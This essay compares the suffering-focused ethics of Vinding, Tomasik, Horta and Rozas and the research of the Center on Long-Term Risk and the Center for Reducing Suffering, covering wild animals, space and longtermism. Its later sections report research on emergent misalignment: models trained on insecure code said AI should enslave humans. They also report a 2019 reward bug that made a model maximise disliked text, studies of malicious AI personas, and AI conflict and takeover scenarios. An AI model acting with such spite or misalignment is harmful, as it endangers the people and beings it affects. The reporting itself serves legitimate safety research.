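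A woman who could fill a lifeless planet with Earth's plants and animals would have no reason to do it for the animals' sake unless she cared about them. If she did care and thought that wild animals were usually happy, she would have a strong reason to go ahead. If she went ahead and was wrong about their happiness, her concern for animals would have created a vast amount of suffering.

Vinding therefore suggests that promoting concern for suffering itself may be safer. He adds that campaigning for veganism or a wider moral circle takes time from other work and can make people hostile. He still considers widening the circle among the more promising causes to support, but doubts that it should get most of our resources.

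Tomasik had raised this worry earlier. Vinding refers readers to a 2015 essay by Tomasik for more on it, and says his own case for promoting concern for suffering draws heavily on that essay. In a passage that Vinding quotes, Tomasik imagines someone who campaigns against climate change and then learns that climate change reduces the suffering of wild animals. The campaign would have been counterproductive. People who have come to care about suffering, by contrast, can change what they work on as they learn more.

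Others had already questioned whether trying to change people's values is a good use of effort. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published *Against moral advocacy* in 2013, and Baumann published *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* in 2017. Vinding lists both in his bibliography.

Horta's approach already deals with part of the problem, though he didn't design it as a reply to Vinding. He argues that animals matter and that most wild animals have bad lives. If the woman with the lifeless planet believed both, she would leave it alone. Keeping antispeciesism separate from environmentalism helps too, since an animal advocate who also loves wilderness may want more of it. But the approach works only if people accept both claims, and Vinding is worried about people who accept that animals matter but keep the idyllic view of nature.

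Accepting both may not be enough. The evidence that suffering prevails in nature is weak, and people who care about animals could later decide that wild lives are good. Vinding would still object to creating more of them, because he doubts that any amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering.

Horta's correction is also about nature, and many future beings may not live there. In the introduction to his book, Vinding imagines a population of 10<sup>32</sup> people, of whom 99.999999 percent are extremely happy and the remaining 10<sup>24</sup> have lives full of extreme suffering. Someone could reject speciesism, recognize how much wild animals suffer, and still welcome this future because nearly everyone in it is happy. To object, they would need a view about how much suffering matters compared with happiness.

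But concern for suffering isn't enough by itself either. By Vinding's count, more than 99.99 percent of sentient beings are not human, even if we include only vertebrates. Someone who cares only about human suffering will ignore all of them. Each kind of advocacy is therefore incomplete without the other. Vinding also recommends telling people about wild animal suffering, so he and Horta differ more in emphasis than in their goals.

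### Suffering-focused ethics and the use of animals

Horta has also adopted the vocabulary of Tomasik and Vinding. *Las éticas centradas en el sufrimiento y sus implicaciones* (Rozas, Cancino Rodezno and Horta, 2021) uses the term "suffering-focused ethics", which Vinding says Tomasik coined. The paper doesn't cite Tomasik, but it cites Vinding's book and an essay by Lukas Gloor on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which is good evidence that Horta and his coauthors knew the term from Tomasik's circle.

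They defend the priority of suffering with two thought experiments. In one, you face a month of the worst possible suffering and a month of the mildest possible pleasure, and you can either raise the pleasure to the greatest possible or reduce the suffering to the mildest possible. Many people would rather reduce the suffering. This may show only that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure, in which case a classical utilitarian would make the same choice.

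In the other case, you can cause great suffering to one stranger and equally great pleasure to another, or do nothing. Many people would do nothing, but that might be because they think it wrong to hurt a stranger, whatever they believe about the relative importance of suffering and pleasure.

Rozas and colleagues argue that if suffering is bad because of what it is like, it is bad whoever experiences it. They conclude that a suffering-focused ethic can't favor humans, and that a view on which only human suffering matters is not properly suffering-focused. If they are right, anyone who consistently promotes suffering-focused ethics also opposes speciesism, though people may be inconsistent in practice.

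Rozas and colleagues mainly criticize the position often called "animal welfare", which accepts the use of animals as long as we minimize their suffering. They say that its supporters accept any harm that a use requires, even though the position may sound suffering-focused. Dairy farmers separate cows from their calves, for example, and circus trainers can't train animals without making them suffer. A supporter of "animal welfare" would ask these farmers and trainers to avoid unnecessary cruelty, but wouldn't ask them to stop using animals.

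Supporters of "animal welfare" treat the use of animals as acceptable from the start, which goes beyond giving animals less weight. Someone who counted an animal's suffering at a hundredth of a human's would still have to check that the animals didn't lose more than a hundred times as much as humans gained. Some uses would fail this test, but supporters of "animal welfare" don't apply it.

Rozas and colleagues conclude that suffering-focused views require us to reject harmful uses of animals as resources. Vinding also opposes such uses, partly because he thinks eating animals makes us care less about them. He asks whether someone who regularly ate Germans would be a good board member for an organization working for better treatment of Germans.

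The argument in the Spanish paper is strong where humans gain only enjoyment, as with circuses and most meat, but weaker for medical research. Suppose an experiment causes 10 units of suffering in mice and prevents 1,000 units in patients. A suffering-focused utilitarian who gives mice and humans equal weight would have to approve of it, while someone with a strict rule against causing suffering would reject it. Rejecting speciesism doesn't settle this disagreement, because the utilitarian would also have to approve of the same experiment on humans.

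## From wild animals to suffering in the far future

Horta claims that suffering prevails in nature on Earth. If typical wild lives contain more suffering than happiness, then starting an ecosystem on a lifeless planet would also add more suffering than happiness to the world. Wild animal suffering could become an s-risk if this were done on a very large scale, such as on a million planets.

But spreading life to more planets would multiply a surplus of happiness as well as a surplus of suffering. Suppose we score Earth's balance of happiness and suffering at −1. A thousand similar planets then total −1,000. If the true score is +1, they total +1,000, and a classical utilitarian should be glad of them. Someone who gives −1 a 60 percent chance and +1 a 40 percent chance should expect −0.2 per planet, which is a reason not to seed planets, but a rather shaky one. The weakness of the evidence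 about cod therefore matters more here than for vaccinating foxes, though not to Vinding, whose objection to creating wild animals doesn't depend on the score.

### Tomasik on spreading nature

In the 2015 essay on wild animals, Tomasik describes three ways in which people could spread nature's suffering. Each needs a different premise:

- Terraforming would give a planet such as Mars Earth-like conditions. The animals would come from Earth, so whatever is true of short-lived animals here is probably true of them there. The premise is that settlers would bring sentient animals, not just crops and microbes, and would leave them to starve and fall ill as they do now.
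- Directed panspermia means sending probes to seed other planets with biological material. Microbes presumably don't suffer, so this leads to suffering only if they survive, evolve into sentient animals (which took about three billion years on Earth) and again produce species that lose most of their young.
- Computer simulations of nature might become so accurate that the animals in them felt pain. This requires digital sentience, the possible capacity of artificial systems to have good or bad experiences. Tomasik calls it "just a matter of time", but doesn't argue there that an accurate simulation would be enough. Someone who thinks that only living brains can feel will see no risk here.

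Horta's argument from reproduction applies most directly to terraforming. To apply to directed panspermia, it would have to hold for life in general. Horta and Rozas think it might, citing the philosopher G. D. O'Brien's point that resources would be finite on other planets too and natural selection would operate there. That is a good reason to expect many early deaths, but it doesn't show how much the organisms that die young would feel.

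Tomasik also sees a possible benefit in space travel. If sentient life is common in the universe but human-like intelligence is rare, most extraterrestrials may resemble Earth's smallest and shortest-lived animals, and robotic probes could help them. But he doesn't conclude that we should hurry, because he thinks faster progress in artificial intelligence and neuroscience could bring other risks of suffering before people have the institutions to control them.

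In the earlier *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) judged that space colonization would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided it. He nevertheless advised people who want to reduce suffering not to oppose colonization. Because many others care deeply about humanity's spread into space, he proposed letting them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering.

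In 2015 he added that he expected a general audience to be less resistant to a campaign against spreading wild animal suffering to space, because it would require nothing of people in their daily lives.

### Horta and Rozas on animals and longtermism

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future should be a priority. Horta and Rozas say that accepting it requires only two premises: that we can influence the long-term future, and that what happens then is very important. Neither premise refers to humans. One longtermist might want human cultures to survive, another to preserve biodiversity, and a third mainly to reduce suffering. Horta and Rozas therefore reject definitions that limit longtermism to the future of humanity and its descendants.

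In a note, they endorse the stronger view that shaping the long-term future for the good of individuals should be our *highest* priority. On this point, Horta is as committed to the far future as anyone at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) or the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS).

Even someone who gives animals less weight than humans has to give them some weight. Horta and Rozas conclude that a longtermist can leave animals out only by assuming that nothing we do will make much difference to how the future goes for them. They spend most of the paper arguing against this assumption, beginning with the animals that humans use.

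Each year, people kill over 80 billion land vertebrates, about two trillion aquatic vertebrates, and perhaps tens of trillions of sentient invertebrates for this purpose. These numbers could rise if the human population grows, if each person eats more animal products, or if farmers turn to smaller animals. The first two have happened in recent decades even as the proportion of vegans increased. Even if the yearly number falls, the total could be enormous because the future is so long. If people cut the killing of land vertebrates by 90 percent but continued for 10,000 years, they would kill 80 trillion, as many as in a thousand years at today's rate.

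The treatment of each animal could also get worse. Farmers moved from land animals to fish and are now moving to invertebrates, and companies already use AI to make animal farming more profitable. Horta and Rozas also discuss synthetic biology, which scientists might use to redesign existing animals by altering their genomes. Breeders have already produced dogs and broiler chickens with severe chronic pain, and genetic engineers could do something similar or worse.

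Their most interesting case is an animal designed to feel *less* pain. Producers might then use it in ways that cause it other kinds of suffering. If the modification failed without anyone noticing, they might also treat an animal in agony as though it felt nothing.

Scientists may eventually build organisms from lifeless components too. Some of these might be sentient, and because they could be very unlike any existing animal, we might not recognize their suffering. Horta and Rozas acknowledge that all this is uncertain, and claim only that past and current trends mean we can't rule it out. Trends such as fish and insect farming show how readily people start using new species, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone will build a sentient organism from scratch.

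### Climate change and life in space

Horta and Rozas expect climate change to harm some wild animals and benefit others in the short term, but they worry more about its later effects. Warming will make cold regions more habitable, including some of the largest land masses on Earth, so many more animals could live on land. The animals best at colonizing new areas tend to be r-selected ones, whose young mostly die. A warmer world could therefore have fewer species but more individuals with short, bad lives.

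Horta and Rozas expect warming to reduce the number of animals in the oceans, because cold water supports denser populations. They think the increase on land may outweigh this decrease but give no figures for either. Tomasik cites estimates that there are about as many copepods in the sea as insects on land. If these are right, a 5 percent fall in copepods would roughly cancel a 5 percent rise in insects. So it isn't clear that warming would increase the total number of wild animals.

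The last route the paper discusses is the spread of life beyond Earth. Horta and Rozas discuss terraforming and directed panspermia, as Tomasik does, but they also consider accidents. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying tardigrades, tiny and extremely hardy invertebrates, crashed on the moon. The tardigrades couldn't have thrived there even if they survived. But engineers can't completely sterilize a spacecraft, so every mission carries some microbes, and bacteria can survive in very harsh conditions. A space agency could in principle start an ecosystem accidentally. Horta and Rozas call this more speculative than the effects of climate change, but potentially more dangerous because it could affect an astronomical number of animals.

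### Waiting for moral progress

Horta and Rozas see no reason to think it highly likely that these problems will go away on their own. A longtermist who cares only about humans might argue that they will, because better technology and better morals could leave our descendants with no need or wish to harm animals. But people can use new technology in ways that are good for humans and terrible for animals, as they did with factory farming. Even people with no wish to harm animals could be indifferent to them, and might fill a planet with wildlife as a side effect of settling it.

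They add that moral progress depends crucially on people promoting concern for animals. They conclude that citing future progress as a reason not to promote that concern is self-defeating, because it helps to prevent that progress.

This is convincing as advice to a whole movement, but less so as advice to one person. A donor who leaves animal advocacy to others and funds malaria nets doesn't stop moral progress. The donor would need to know how much difference *more* advocacy would make. The charge of self-defeat also doesn't apply to hopes about technology. If meat grown from cells became cheaper than chicken, people might stop farming chickens without caring about them any more than they do now. But that wouldn't help animals on a terraformed planet, because nobody would have put them there for food.

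### What Horta took from the two centers

The paper is clear evidence that Horta knew the centers' work. In their note on digital sentience, Horta and Rozas cite the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote when the organization was still called the Foundational Research Institute. Althaus and Gloor observe that people usually imagine either human extinction or utopia, and so overlook futures in which humans or misaligned AI settle space and create vast suffering. Horta and Rozas cite them, along with two papers by other authors, for the narrower point that the usual arguments for giving sentient beings moral consideration would also apply to artificial ones.

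They also cite two works by Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering. *Longtermism and Animal Advocacy* (2020) is one of seven works they list on longtermist views that include all sentient beings. *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is one of two they cite for the claim that harm to animals could add up to an immense total over time. Announcing that book on the center's website, Baumann wrote that it was mainly for longtermist effective altruists, who until then had no single comprehensive introduction to s-risks.

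These citations show a modest influence in return. Each appears alongside others, and Horta and Rozas don't credit Althaus, Gloor or Baumann with a particular step in the argument. The first of the seven works is Horta's own *Making a Stand for Animals*, so the idea wasn't new to him in 2024. Horta and Rozas write about "risks of future suffering" and don't use the term "s-risk".

The 2024 paper doesn't cite Tomasik or Vinding. Tomasik had discussed terraforming and directed panspermia nine years earlier, in an essay that Horta cited in the 2020 Italian version of his paper on the idyllic view. Horta may well have got these examples from Tomasik, but the paper contains no evidence that he did.

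### CLR's focus on malicious and conflicting AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) explains its wider reasoning in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which cites sources as recent as 2023. The guide uses Baumann's classification, which sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of pursuing another goal, as with factory farming. An agential s-risk involves someone who causes suffering on purpose. A natural s-risk happens without anyone's intervention, for example if animals on distant planets suffer as wild animals do on Earth.

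Spreading wildlife through space counts as incidental, and CLR cites Horta's 2010 paper on the idyllic view of nature on this point. It also cites his 2017 work on intervention in nature for the possibility that people will stay unconcerned about wild animals because humans usually don't cause their suffering. CLR's 2016 research plan had also cited Horta on wild animals.

But CLR worries more about advanced technology than about wild animals. In the guide, it says the most likely foreseeable cause of s-risks is the use of such technology by people or AI systems that are willing to cause massive suffering for the sake of their goals, even if they don't want the suffering itself. A future civilization might force huge numbers of digital minds to do its computing, or run simulations of evolution in which generations of organisms suffer. CLR suspects that the incentives to create biological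 life will be fairly weak by comparison, except among people who value untouched nature for its own sake and wouldn't accept a digital substitute.

CLR's current work is narrower still. According to its *Research* page, two agendas cover most of it. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, CLR says it is mainly concerned with powerful AI *deliberately* creating suffering. Its researchers study how language models come to have traits such as spite, sadism and a desire to punish. They think these traits come in bundles, or "personas", so training a model to show one trait may bring out others.

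There is some evidence that training could make an AI malicious, and therefore dangerous, without the developer intending it. Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers at CLR, trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave such answers up to half the time.

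The other agenda is about conflict between AI systems. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before seeing what the other has done. They can't both get 60 percent, so they end up in conflict. A "safe Pareto improvement" changes how they bargain so that both are better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, they might agree to bargain as before, but to simulate any war instead of fighting it and accept the result.

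The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) used to emphasize conflict even more. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor described CLR's main concern as suffering that AI systems deliberately create during conflict, whereas the persona agenda also covers malice outside conflict. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR's plans for 2026 were to hire one to three more researchers for its empirical work and to turn its bargaining research into practical requests to AI companies.

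Neither agenda cites Horta, which isn't surprising because neither is about animals. The omission doesn't mean that CLR has rejected his arguments. The persona agenda does touch on the spread of life, though, since CLR would prefer that a misaligned AI stay out of space.

### CRS's focus on AI and space

An older page by the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) lists three pillars of its research: suffering-focused moral views, the overall strategic situation, and the search for high-priority interventions. In 2026 CRS chose more specific subjects, and it now says it expects AI and space to be especially important in its near-term work. It has also launched an essay contest on how space governance could help reduce suffering.

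CRS argues that suffering matters equally regardless of who experiences it or when. It concludes that if most sentient beings will live in the far future, and many will be animals or artificial minds, reducing s-risks should come first. CRS has the equivalent of about three full-time staff. It is trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers on AI or space governance, and plans to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January.

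CRS is now the closer of the two centers to Horta's concerns. A rule about who may take living things to other planets, and under what conditions, would bear directly on the dangers that Horta and Rozas describe. CRS has also recently published posts on wild animal suffering and on the neglect of animals in AI governance. Horta's name doesn't appear in the opening paragraphs of these posts, the contest announcement, the open questions on AI and space, or the call for funds. This is weak evidence that CRS no longer draws on his work, because writers seldom put citations in opening paragraphs.

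### Where they disagree

Horta and Rozas, CLR and CRS hardly disagree about whose suffering matters. All of them count animals, and all would count digital minds that could suffer. They differ more in whom they address. Horta and Rozas write for longtermists with almost any goal, including those who want as much happiness as possible. Like the woman with the lifeless planet, such a reader could care about animals and still support terraforming. CLR and CRS avoid this result by starting from the view that reducing suffering takes priority.

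They disagree more about what is likely. Horta and Rozas discuss digital sentience only in a note, calling it less feasible than creating new animals by modifying existing ones, but perhaps more feasible than building organisms from scratch. This ranking doesn't account for scale. If a digital catastrophe were a tenth as likely as a biological one but involved a thousand times as many equally miserable minds, its expected suffering would be a hundred times greater. CLR cites several authors who think digital minds will be cheaper to create and more productive than biological ones, which would make them far more numerous. How much they would suffer depends on whether they can feel, which CLR concedes is controversial.

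Horta and Rozas also differ from CLR over what will happen by default. In the guide, CLR argues that if no s-risk occurs, future people will probably eliminate familiar kinds of severe suffering without our help, especially if AI does what humans intend. It mentions cultivated meat and the historical growth of moral concern. Horta and Rozas are much less hopeful about this for animals. But CLR is unsure that anyone will help wild animals without advocacy in the near term, so the difference is mostly about farmed animals.

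Horta and Rozas want people to promote concern for animals. CLR agrees that this could reduce several kinds of s-risk but, like Vinding, worries that it could backfire. One of CLR's reasons is that AI training can go wrong. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. If developers trained a powerful AI to care about animals and made a similar mistake, it might try to make animals suffer. An AI that had never learned to care about them would be safer in this respect. The scenario is speculative and isn't much of a reason to stop talking to people about farms, but it matters more for those who decide what to train an AI to value.

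We also can't infer from CLR's choice of research exactly what it thinks is most likely. In the persona agenda, CLR says no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, so it wants research that will be useful in many scenarios. An organization could choose to study malicious AI because few others do, or because its staff know how to run experiments on language models, and still agree with Horta about wild animals.

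Some of CLR's own researchers have questioned the focus on the far future. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Sylvester Kollin and three colleagues suggest that when we have no idea whether an action will turn out well in the long run, we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. They argue that this favors helping in the near term. Horta and Rozas, by contrast, treat our ability to influence the long-term future as fairly uncontroversial. If Kollin and his colleagues are right, vaccinating wild animals today might be a better use of money than trying to prevent the spread of wildlife to Mars.
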